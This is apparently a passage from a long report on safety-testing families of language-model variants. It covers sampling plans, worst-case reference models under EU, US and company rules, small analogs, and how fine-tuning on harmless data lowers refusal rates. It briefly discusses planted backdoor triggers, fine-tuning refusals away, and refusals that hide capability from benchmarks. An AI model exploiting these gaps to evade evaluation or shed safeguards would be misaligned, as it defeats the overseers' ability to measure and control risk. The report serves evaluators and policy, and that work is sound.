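The researchers could use the full results to calculate how many of the six faults each sampling method would have found. Dissimilarity sampling searches for variants that share as few options as possible. The figures for random and dissimilarity sampling are averages over 100 draws.

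| Method | Variants tested | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| JHipster team's own choice | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 |
| Dissimilar variants | 12 | 2.8 |
| Every pair of features | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
| Dissimilar variants | 41 | 4.7 |
| Every triple of features | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| Dissimilar variants | 126 | 4.7 |
| All variants with the most or the fewest options on | 574 | 2 |

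Random sampling did nearly as well as pairwise sampling on average, but the two are good at finding different faults. The rarest fault, caused by combining the MongoDB database with social-network login, affected 128 variants, or 0.5%. A pairwise sample always includes at least one of them, while a random sample of 41 has only an 18% chance of doing so. The four-feature fault affected 1,468 variants. Pairwise sampling missed it, but a random sample of 41 has a 91% chance of including an affected variant. Coverage is therefore most useful for rare faults with a simple cause.

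The JHipster team's 12 variants all passed. With a failure rate of 35.7%, 12 random variants would all pass only about once in 200 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The team had picked combinations of popular options, and fewer than 20% of installations used Gradle. It had also tested the same 12 after every code change for several weeks, so it would probably have found and fixed any fault in them. The official release of a language model may likewise be a poor guide to versions that nobody has checked, because its developer has tested it repeatedly and fixed the problems found.

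The JHipster developers had reasonable grounds for testing popular options. A fault in one affects many users and forces an emergency release, and a random sample might miss it. They could also run only a few tests, because their free testing service ran just five jobs at a time. Their 12 tests gave some assurance about the most popular options, but not about the rest of the product line.

### Why training changes do not fit such a table

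JHipster's options are discrete, and its developers have listed them. A single file contains most of the questions a user can answer, and the researchers read the possible variants from it. Gradle is the same program in every variant that uses it, so if it fails with MariaDB once, it will fail with MariaDB every time, and one test of the combination is enough.

Some differences between language models are almost as tidy. A variant either has a web browser or doesn't, and a quantized copy uses one of a limited number of formats. Coverage sampling suits these features fairly well.

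Fine-tuning is different because writing "yes" in its column treats 80 separate training runs as one option. The runs differ in their data, how long they lasted and how strongly each example changed the weights. Duration and strength vary continuously, and nobody can list every possible dataset. Testing one fine-tune with a browser therefore doesn't cover the other 79. The evaluator could split the column by subject or training method, but two medical fine-tunes may still behave differently because of a few hundred examples missing from both models' descriptions.

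Test outcomes are also less clear-cut for language models than for JHipster, where a variant either builds or fails. A model's answers vary between runs, so an evaluator who tests a combination only once may miss a problem it causes.

### The expected worst case

One test may be enough if the evaluator is sure that no variant complies with a larger share of harmful requests than variant *w*. If *w* stays below the 10% threshold, so does every other variant in the family. For Larch, this confidence would reduce the number of tests needed to support the claim that no variant is unsafe from 190, with a random sample, to one.

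American emission law uses this design for engines. Manufacturers group their engines into families, which the federal regulation *§ 86.096-24 Test vehicles and engines* (eCFR) defines as engines that are expected to have similar emissions throughout their useful life. Engines in the same family must also be identical in a list of physical respects. Every version in a family must meet the emission limits, but the manufacturer doesn't have to test each one.

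The Environmental Protection Agency may name the engine to test, or the rules for that type of engine may specify it. Otherwise, under eCFR's *§ 1065.401 Test engine selection*, manufacturers should use engineering judgement to pick the version "most likely to exceed an emission standard". Without other information, they can consider which version has the highest fuel rate, load, speed or sales volume. Higher sales increase the harm if that version exceeds the standard, though they don't make each engine dirtier.

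For heavy-duty truck engines, the rule is more specific. Under eCFR's *§ 1036.235 Testing requirements for certification*, the manufacturer tests pollutants on the version that injects the most fuel per cylinder in each combustion cycle at maximum torque. If several versions tie, it tests the one with the highest fuel rate at rated speed. Fuel volume is only a convenient measure of the expected worst case, so if engineering judgement suggests that another version is more likely to exceed a limit, the manufacturer must test that one instead.

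The EPA can also check the manufacturer's choice. It can test any version in the family, require a test of a second engine, or repeat the manufacturer's test and treat its own result as official. Before a repeat test, it can set the engine's adjustable parts anywhere within their practical range. It can also look for a defeat device, a design feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to let an outside evaluator pick any variant and choose its prompt, tools and temperature.

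A family may have more than one worst case. eCFR's *§ 86.1828-01 Emission data vehicle selection* requires cold-weather tests of some cars for both carbon monoxide and certain hydrocarbons. If the manufacturer expects one car to be worst for carbon monoxide and another to be worst for the hydrocarbons, it has to test both cars. The same problem arises with Larch, because the most capable variant may not be the one most willing to help an attacker.

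Engineers have a physical reason to expect more pollution from an engine that burns more fuel. Evaluators of language models often have to rely on a rougher guess about which variants are dangerous, and an extreme variant is not always dangerous. In JHipster, for example, the number of options switched on did not cause the failures. The 574 variants with the most or the fewest options on failed 33% of the time, slightly less than the product line as a whole, and revealed only two of the six faults.

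### Choosing 20 variants of Larch

Under the EU's method, the evaluator would test 5% of each of Larch's six groups, rounded up so that every group has at least one test. That comes to 12 tests: four fine-tunes, three quantized copies, two variants with changed prompts or tools, and one variant from each of the other three groups. The evaluator could use the remaining eight tests on variants that are novel or have caused complaints. The full 15% share would require at least 30 tests, more than the 20 available.

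For pairwise coverage, the evaluator could describe each variant by five features: the size it derives from (three values), the checkpoint it derives from (four), the change to its weights (none, fine-tuning, distillation or merging), whether it is quantized, and whether its prompt and tools are the standard ones. Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Low Can We Go?* that if no two combinations in a set can occur in the same variant, a plan needs at least one test for each. A variant derives from one checkpoint and has one kind of change, so the 4 × 4 combinations of these two features require at least 16 tests. A standard arrangement called an orthogonal array covers every pair in exactly 16 tests, provided that every combination exists.

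Many of these pairs do not exist among Larch's 200 variants. The evaluator can create some by quantizing a merged model or giving it a browser, and can drop those that nobody is likely to build. A larger problem is that the 16 tests include only four of the 80 fine-tunes, which probably differ from each other more than the variants in any other group do.

To test worst-case capability, the evaluator would choose the 30-billion-parameter model at its strongest checkpoint, without quantization and with the best tools available. For propensity, the evaluator would start with fine-tunes that their makers advertise as refusing nothing, and merges that include such a model. A single failure shows that the family contains an unsafe variant. If all of them pass, the evaluator still learns little about the share of unsafe variants among the rest, because the tested variants were not chosen at random.

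The evaluator can combine targeted and random selection to avoid depending on a single assumption. Suppose eight tests go to the suspected worst variants and the other 12 to a random sample of the remaining 192. If all 20 pass, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 41 of those 192 (21%) are unsafe. Using all 20 tests on a random sample would have given a limit of 13% for the whole family. When the main concern is deliberate misuse, the weaker limit is probably worth accepting, because an attacker is likely to look first at the same eight variants.

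## When may a tested model stand in for a weaker or similar one?

Under the worst-case design, an evaluator tests one variant thoroughly and leaves many others untested. Suppose the evaluator of the Larch family has fully tested the 30-billion-parameter model and judged its risk acceptable. The developer now wants to release the 2-billion-parameter model without repeating the tests, arguing that a weaker model should be less dangerous. This argument has three premises.

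1. A model that is at least as capable as another is at least as risky.
2. The tested model is at least as capable as the untested one.
3. The tested model's risk is acceptable.

If all three premises are true, the untested model's risk is acceptable too. The tested model then serves as a *reference model*, a fully assessed model whose result supports the release of another. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is false. The likelihood of a false premise depends on whether the danger comes from capability, propensity or safeguards.

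### When the danger depends on capability

Much of AI safety testing already assumes that risk rises with capability. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that AI companies implicitly treat low benchmark scores as evidence of safety. For example, a model that fails a biology quiz probably can't help anyone build a bioweapon.

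But a model that is more capable overall can be weaker at a particular skill. The larger Larch may score higher on every general exam and still do worse at chemistry than a small fine-tune trained on chemistry papers. A small model with a web browser may also find information that a large model without one can't. The evaluator therefore has to compare the models on the dangerous skill itself, and work equally hard to bring out that skill in both.

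A weaker model can also be more dangerous than a stronger one if it is cheaper to run. Suppose an attacker's budget covers five attempts with the stronger model, each with a 20% chance of success, or 100 attempts with the weaker one, each with a 2% chance. If attempts are independent and the attacker can recognize a success, the chance of at least one success is 67% with the stronger model and 87% with the weaker one. This probably overstates the weaker model's advantage, because real attempts by one model are probably correlated. For example, a model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge will lack it on every attempt. A stronger model can most safely stand in for a weaker one when the stronger model almost never succeeds, even over many attempts.

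### When the danger depends on propensity or safeguards

Let c be the chance that a model's help is good enough to cause the harm, q the chance that the model gives this help when someone asks, and s the chance that the exchange gets past any filter. Treating these as separate steps, the risk from one harmful request is

r = c × q × s.

Suppose the developer runs the large Larch on its own servers behind a filter, and publishes the weights of the small one.

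| | Large model, hosted | Small model, downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| c: the help is good enough | 50% | 20% |
| q: the model gives it | 2% | 60% |
| s: it gets past the filter | 10% | 100% |
| r: risk from one request | 0.1% | 12% |

The small model is much less capable, yet a harmful request to it is 120 times as likely to succeed. Comparing capability constrains only c. Some compressed model variants also keep level general scores while their refusal rates fall.

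Some dangers grow as capability falls. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the European Union's guide for developers, lists propensities that can create large-scale risk. These include colluding with other models, resisting changes to the model's goals, performing unreliably, and "hallucinating", or stating falsehoods as fact. Weaker models are often worse in the last two respects. For example, an agent may delete the wrong database because it isn't capable enough to avoid the mistake.

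The table also shows why it matters what makes the reference model acceptable. The large Larch is low risk because it refuses and its developer filters the traffic, not because it lacks the skill. The small Larch does not automatically inherit either protection. If the large model had been unable to do the harm at all, the result would have carried over to every weaker variant, whatever its refusal rate. Transformer reports that inferring safety from low scores may soon stop working as models improve. Once that happens, developers have to rely on refusals and filters, and they need evidence that each variant has them.

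### Why evaluators test the most capable version

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by testing the reference model with its protections removed. With q and s both set to 100%, the risk from a request equals c, its maximum for that model. Suppose the evaluator trains the large Larch not to refuse, gives it the best available tools, switches off the filter and finds that it succeeds in 3% of attempts. The risk from a request to any variant that is no more capable is then at most 3%, whatever that variant's prompt, refusal rate or hosting. The evaluator still has to show that the variant is no more capable, which is hard when someone has fine-tuned it on dangerous material.

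Samwald and colleagues build a similar idea into the EU's rules. Developers should test a model with as much skill as the people who might misuse it, which can mean fine-tuning it and giving it tools. After release, they should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, which may be a "helpful-only" version trained to answer without refusing.

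*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies usually don't test the most important versions, which are models trained specifically for one dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, to find out how capable the underlying model can become at it. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports did not make clear whether it had. One commenter recalled arguing in 2022, when his team was starting this kind of testing, that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning.

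Another commenter pointed out that the most capable version doesn't exist yet on release day, because outsiders later build better scaffolds. A reply agreed but noted that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't appear to test those either. Later scaffolds still limit what a worst-case test can show. If a new scaffold raises the reference model's success rate from 3% to 10%, the upper bound for every weaker variant rises too.

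OpenAI used this whole argument when it released its downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, and this was part of the case for releasing the models. Because the researchers had tried to maximize its dangerous skills, the comparison didn't depend on gpt-oss continuing to refuse harmful requests. The conclusion still relied on their training being about as good as an attacker's and on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

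### The European Union's test

The EU has turned the argument into a formal test in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, dates to 10 July 2025. The chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, a 30-billion-parameter Larch would reach that threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. Many real families of Larch's size fall below that threshold.

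The Code is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission starts enforcing them a year later.

Under the test, a *safe reference model* must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report received by the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has the weights and everything else a full assessment would need. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

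A new model may then count as a "similarly safe or safer model" if it meets three conditions:

- After a structured search for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
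- No known difference in design, capabilities, propensities, available tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

A model counts as similarly safe for one risk at a time. The Code names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The small Larch could count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation, where a persuasive style might matter more than expert knowledge.

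If a model has this status for a given risk, the developer need not arrange outside evaluations of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the update that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. The developer must still write the report and use it to explain to the AI Office how both the reference model and the new one meet their criteria.

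Under a separate, simpler exemption in the Code, a developer need not protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption depends on capability alone, with no condition about refusals. That makes some sense, since a thief could train the refusals away and still have a model no more capable than the public one.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a new scaffold reveals that the model is much better at hacking than the tests suggested. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped for the models that relied on the old one. At 20 business days per evaluation, six months is generous for one affected model but less so for a dozen. The developer's other duties still apply during this time. If the new evidence undermines its reasons for calling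 a model's risk acceptable, it has to update its report within a reasonable time and reduce the risk before going on.

### How wide the safety margin should be

Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement errors and gaps in the developer's knowledge, but they don't specify how wide. The standard error from the discussion of single tests shows how large measurement errors can be.

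Suppose the reference model and the new model each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the new model could still be up to 3.6 points better. The evaluator could rule out any improvement only if the new model scored 56.4% or less. The margin shrinks if the evaluator compares the answers question by question and the two models tend to get the same questions right.

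A strict reading of "all lower than or equal" would fail even an identical copy of the reference model. If chance decides which of the two scores higher, the copy has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on each benchmark. With ten benchmarks, it would pass only about once in a thousand tries. So the test needs some tolerance, but more tolerance leaves a smaller safety margin. A developer that tolerates a gain of 3.6 points on every benchmark accepts models that are probably a little more capable than the reference.

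If each accepted model could become the next reference, small gains would add up, so that five steps of two points each would amount to ten. The Code seems to prevent this, because a model released after the chapter must complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference, and a model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it. A developer might respond that it completed everything the Code required for that model. A sentence explicitly forbidding such chains would remove the ambiguity.

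### Older models and light-weight benchmarks

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the chapter name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models already available in the EU. Their developers had tested them, but not under these rules. The premise that such a model's risk is acceptable rests partly on nobody having reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

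The exception had a practical reason: no model had been through the chapter's assessment on the day the chapter appeared, so without it there would have been nothing to compare new models with. Months of public use without serious incidents are also some evidence of safety, though weak evidence about rare disasters. The exception becomes less useful for leading models over time, since a new model must not score materially higher than the reference model. It remains available for small, cheap models, which may reach far more people than the reference model did. According to the Code, reach is one of the features that can make a risk systemic.

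The other weak point is the use of lightweight, typically automated benchmarks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for developers to adapt, suggests several such tests for hacking and biology, but warns that the scores don't clearly map to a model's capacity for real-world harm. If two models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can't show which is more dangerous. The scores may also miss differences on long tasks, where one model keeps working towards a goal for hours and the other stops early.

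Refusals can hide capability as well. Suppose the reference model can correctly answer 60% of the questions and the new model 70%, but the new model refuses a quarter of the questions and the grader marks refusals as wrong. The new model then scores 52.5% and appears weaker. Someone who fine-tuned away the refusals would get the more capable model.

The Code partly answers these worries. The benchmarks must be relevant and at least state of the art, and the developer must run them under the same measure as its other evaluations. That measure calls for serious efforts to bring out a model's abilities, and evaluators should have enough resources to find refusals that artificially lower the scores. A quick run with a default prompt would probably not satisfy it.

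The condition on known differences also covers much that benchmarks miss, because it explicitly includes propensities and safeguards. In the earlier example, the small Larch refuses far less often than the large one and has no filter. If the developer knows this, the small model should fail the condition no matter how low its scores.

The remaining weakness is the word "known", because a developer that never measures the refusal rates of both models may not know that they differ. Under the Code, developers are supposed to widen their safety margin when they lack information, but the exemption also removes the outside evaluators who would be most likely to find what the developer missed. A reasonable minimum would be to run the same propensity tests on both models, which takes far less work than a full evaluation.

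### From derived models to similar ones

An earlier version of the Code relied on a model's descent from a safe model rather than its similarity to one. Under the risk analysis commitments in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers are to take "safe originator models" into account. METR's sample policy for that draft uses the term "safely derived models". It would let a developer that makes minor modifications to an assessed model skip some or all of the assessment of the new model, if the reasons for thinking the original acceptable clearly apply to the new one. It also exempts such models from outside assessment before release. By August 2025, METR's updated sample policy (METR, 2025) had changed the corresponding heading to "Similarly safe or safer models", matching the final Code.

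Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) praised the draft for avoiding duplicated work on derived models. Hugging Face had an interest in that result because many of the models it hosts are derivatives. The draft would still save work, since a developer that publishes four quantized copies of an assessed model would otherwise have to conduct four nearly identical investigations.

The final test is broader because it does not require common ancestry. The large Larch could be the reference for the small one even if the developer trained them separately, and so could a rival's model if the developer had enough information about it. A derived model starts from its parent's weights, which is a reason to expect the two to behave similarly. That reason is absent for unrelated models with equal scores, which may have learned quite different behaviour from different data.

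But descent from a tested model doesn't guarantee similarity either. A model fine-tuned to remove refusals is still a descendant, and making one takes little computing power. Under the final wording, a developer has to consider the differences between the two models, whatever their origin. This makes the test better suited to catching dangerous descendants, but more dependent on what the developer knows when the models are unrelated.

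### What developers and California require for modified versions

Under developers' policies, whether a changed model needs new tests depends mostly on how much its capability has risen. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report. Its examples include incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as changes in how people can use a model, such as publishing its weights.

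Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method). Six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered an assessment. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a later version of a model gets a further risk assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

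Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August 2025, is an example of such a rule in use. According to the card, the model met neither of the policy's conditions relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment, though Anthropic voluntarily ran some of the tests. Claude Opus 4 was slightly weaker than the new model, not stronger, so the case for relying on its results was that the gain in capability was small.

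Retesting only after a fourfold increase in compute would miss a variant that is as capable as its parent but refuses far less. This is tolerable if the original assessment measured a version without refusals, because the limit on c still holds. It matters much more if the parent was acceptable only because of its safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues use a wider set of triggers. Developers should update a model's report if its capabilities, propensities or available tools change materially, including through further training or more computing power while it runs. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market. The report should also describe each version on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ.

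California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, leaves more to the developer. A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the computation used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. It doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Readers can then compare companies' definitions and criticize weak ones, but two companies may treat the same change differently.

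Rules of this kind apply mainly to the developers of large models and cover little of what outsiders do to the weights. According to the third draft, anyone who modifies a model was expected to have duties only for the modification itself. Most of Larch's 80 outside fine-tunes would therefore reach the public without anyone making the comparison.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A small model might also stand in for a larger one. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also publish a small "analog" of it. Outside researchers could then look for dangers in the small model without access to the large one.

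The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model and a similar design. The company would train it on the same data, then distil the large model into it, and publish the analog's weights within one to three months of the large model's release. For an analog with 8 billion parameters, the paper estimates a total cost of $92,759, of which $70,053 pays for the initial training. The total is about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, partly because the company can reuse its data and software.

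Upadhyay and colleagues support the proposal mainly with experiments on steering vectors. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. In one experiment, Oozeer and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, and found a vector that almost eliminated that behaviour. They then translated the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Lee and colleagues moved seven vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, and these worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

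These results are encouraging for research, but they are not evidence that a safety test carries over. The researchers could test each translated vector on the larger model, whereas someone who finds no dangerous behaviour in an analog and has no access to the original can't make that check. The models in the steering experiments described were also closer in size than those in the proposal, with the small model having at least 12% as many parameters as the large one, well above the 5% limit. Lee and colleagues found that models from 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways, which covers a wider range but concerns only one part of the network.

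A more basic difficulty is that some abilities become visible only in larger models. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that, according to several studies, capability grows smoothly with size rather than in sudden jumps. But smooth improvement on each step of a task can still produce a sharp rise in the success rate for the whole task. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row, and the analog has a 70% chance of completing each one. It finishes the attack 0.08% of the time, so 100 attempts would probably all fail. If the large model has a 95% chance on each step, it finishes 36% of the time. A tester who measured single steps could predict this better, but would still need results from several model sizes to estimate how quickly the per-step success rate rises with size.

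Upadhyay and colleagues also make two claims about the analog that are hard to reconcile. They support its usefulness by citing compression methods that lose less than 2% of a large model's capability, but they reassure companies and security officials that it would lack the original's full performance. An analog that lost so little would be nearly as dangerous to publish as the original. Losing much more capability would make it safer to publish but less useful as a warning of what the original can do.

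An analog is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the small model turns out to have a backdoor or deceive its users, the shared data and distillation give investigators a reason to look for the same fault in the large one. If it behaves well, the large model still needs its own tests, especially for skills the small one was too weak to show.

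## Does a safety result survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tunes by outsiders make up 80 of Larch's 200 variants, more than any other group. Suppose the evaluator knows how often the parent model refuses harmful requests, and a hospital then trains that model on harmless medical questions. The hospital's version may refuse much less often, although nobody intended it to. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe an early demonstration by Qi and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca or Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers.

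### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Every example in a typical harmless dataset pairs a request with a helpful answer, so training on it may teach the model to comply more. *DataShield* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that models still recognize harmful requests after such training but comply more readily with requests in general. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that a routing mechanism on the model's output side produces refusals, and that training on harmless data disrupts this mechanism. In both explanations, the model's knowledge of what is harmful stays intact, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and fairly easy to restore.

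Another explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients that preserve safety lie in a small number of directions, while the gradients for learning a task spread over many more. The two often partly oppose each other, so learning the task also pushes the model away from refusing. When the researchers removed the conflicting part of each update, the models learned the task and kept nearly all their refusals. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

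This account is still disputed. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that could not separate safety updates from capability updates in this way. Han and Takahashi tested 14 public models and some larger ones, and found that the internal direction associated with refusal had sometimes moved far from the parent model's. But this movement was only weakly linked to how much the model had deteriorated overall.

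In the best-controlled experiment, Fraser and colleagues varied the training data. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, replaced the original answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on them with the same procedure they had used for the original answers. The model became only slightly less safe than it had been at the start, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was safer. Training on the original answers reduced safety far more. The loss of refusals therefore comes mainly from the new content or style of the data, not from the fine-tuning procedure itself.

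Researchers don't agree on which features of the data matter. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists candidates including similarity to the original safety training and particular kinds of content, and itself tracks how far the weights drift in dangerous directions during training. Fraser et al. report that He et al. found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm. This fits poorly with the results below, in which mathematics was the least harmful training subject.

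### Sixteen fine-tunes under one recipe

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing lost refusals. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four models on up to five subjects each, which gave 16 pairs of model and subject. They describe the models as four families, although two are Llama models. For every pair, they used LoRA at rank 16 with a learning rate of 0.00002 and trained for one epoch (one pass through the data).

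They then measured refusals on seven benchmarks with about 4,000 prompts in total and averaged the seven refusal rates. The table gives the parent's average and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Parent's refusal rate | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
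| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than their parents. Training on maths changed refusal rates little, while training on Dolly lowered them by at least 26 percentage points in every model. Training on code had almost no effect on Qwen but cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Neither the subject nor the model is therefore enough on its own to predict the change.

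Two case studies, each with its own training data, show how much a safety result can depend on the test. In the first, Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about unlawful lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A general benchmark would have missed most of this change. But the parent model already did poorly on the lending prompts, and the percentages for those prompts are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of about 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none.

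Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam hardly changed. An evaluator who tested only the model's medical ability would have missed the drop in refusals.

### Predicting the next fine-tune

The mean of the 16 changes is −23.5 points, with a standard deviation s of 18.1. An evaluator might be tempted to subtract 23.5 points from the parent's refusal rate and use the result for an untested fine-tune. To see how far off that could be, the evaluator needs a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the next single result 95% of the time:

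mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

Here n is 16 and t is 2.131, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from so few results. The interval is −23.5 ± 39.8, or from −63.2 to +16.3 points. If the parent refuses 80% of harmful requests, the next fine-tune might refuse anywhere from 17% to 96% of them.

This prediction interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the mean, which runs from about −33 to −14. The evaluator needs the wider interval because they want to predict the result for one particular fine-tune. More data would narrow the confidence interval for the mean but have little effect on the prediction interval. With an unlimited number of pairs and the same spread, the prediction interval's half-width would shrink only from 39.8 to about 35.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between fine-tunes.

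A Larch variant counts as unsafe if it complies with more than 10% of harmful requests. Even if the parent refused every harmful request, the interval for a fine-tune's refusal rate would extend down to 37%. No result on the parent can therefore support the claim that an untested fine-tune is safe.

The calculation also assumes 16 independent results from a bell-shaped distribution. The pairs are not independent, since five share one Llama model, another five share the other, and four share the Dolly data. If they carried only as much information as four independent results, t would rise to 3.182 and the half-width to about 64 points. The bell shape is also doubtful. None of the 16 models refused more after training, so the top of the interval is probably too optimistic.

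Narrowing the question to one subject helps in some cases. With four results each, the same formula gives a range of −12 to +5 points for a new model trained on maths and −64 to −7 for one trained on Dolly. For code, the half-width is 95 points, almost the whole scale.

Even the maths interval depends on the light recipe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained three models on the same problems for 20 epochs, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that longer training, full fine-tuning or a different rank could change their results, and outsiders who publish fine-tunes of Larch will have used all three.

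### How far to trust the measurements

Seth and colleagues ran each fine-tune once, so their table can't show how much results vary between repeat runs. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca for five epochs, using five random seeds for each combination and saving a checkpoint after every epoch. Including the runs on self-generated answers, they had 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and used a grading model to judge whether it complied with each one.

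With the original answers, compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. The exact rate depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of requests under one seed and 82% under another, with identical data and settings. Scores also varied across repeated tests of the same checkpoint, and this variation was larger for fine-tuned models than for their parents.

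The gap between the highest and lowest of five results from a normal distribution averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. The 16 changes in the SafeTune table have a standard deviation of 18, so chance differences can explain only about 5% of their variance. But five of the changes, including all four for maths, are smaller than 6 points, and a different seed could plausibly have reversed the sign of some of them. SafeTune's noise is probably lower than 4 points, because SafeTune averages seven benchmarks and uses the least random setting.

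A more serious question is whether the graders measured safety at all. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings for each model-dataset pair. They tested each checkpoint on 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. Llama Guard labeled each answer as harmful or not, and the SORRY-Bench grader labeled whether the model had complied.

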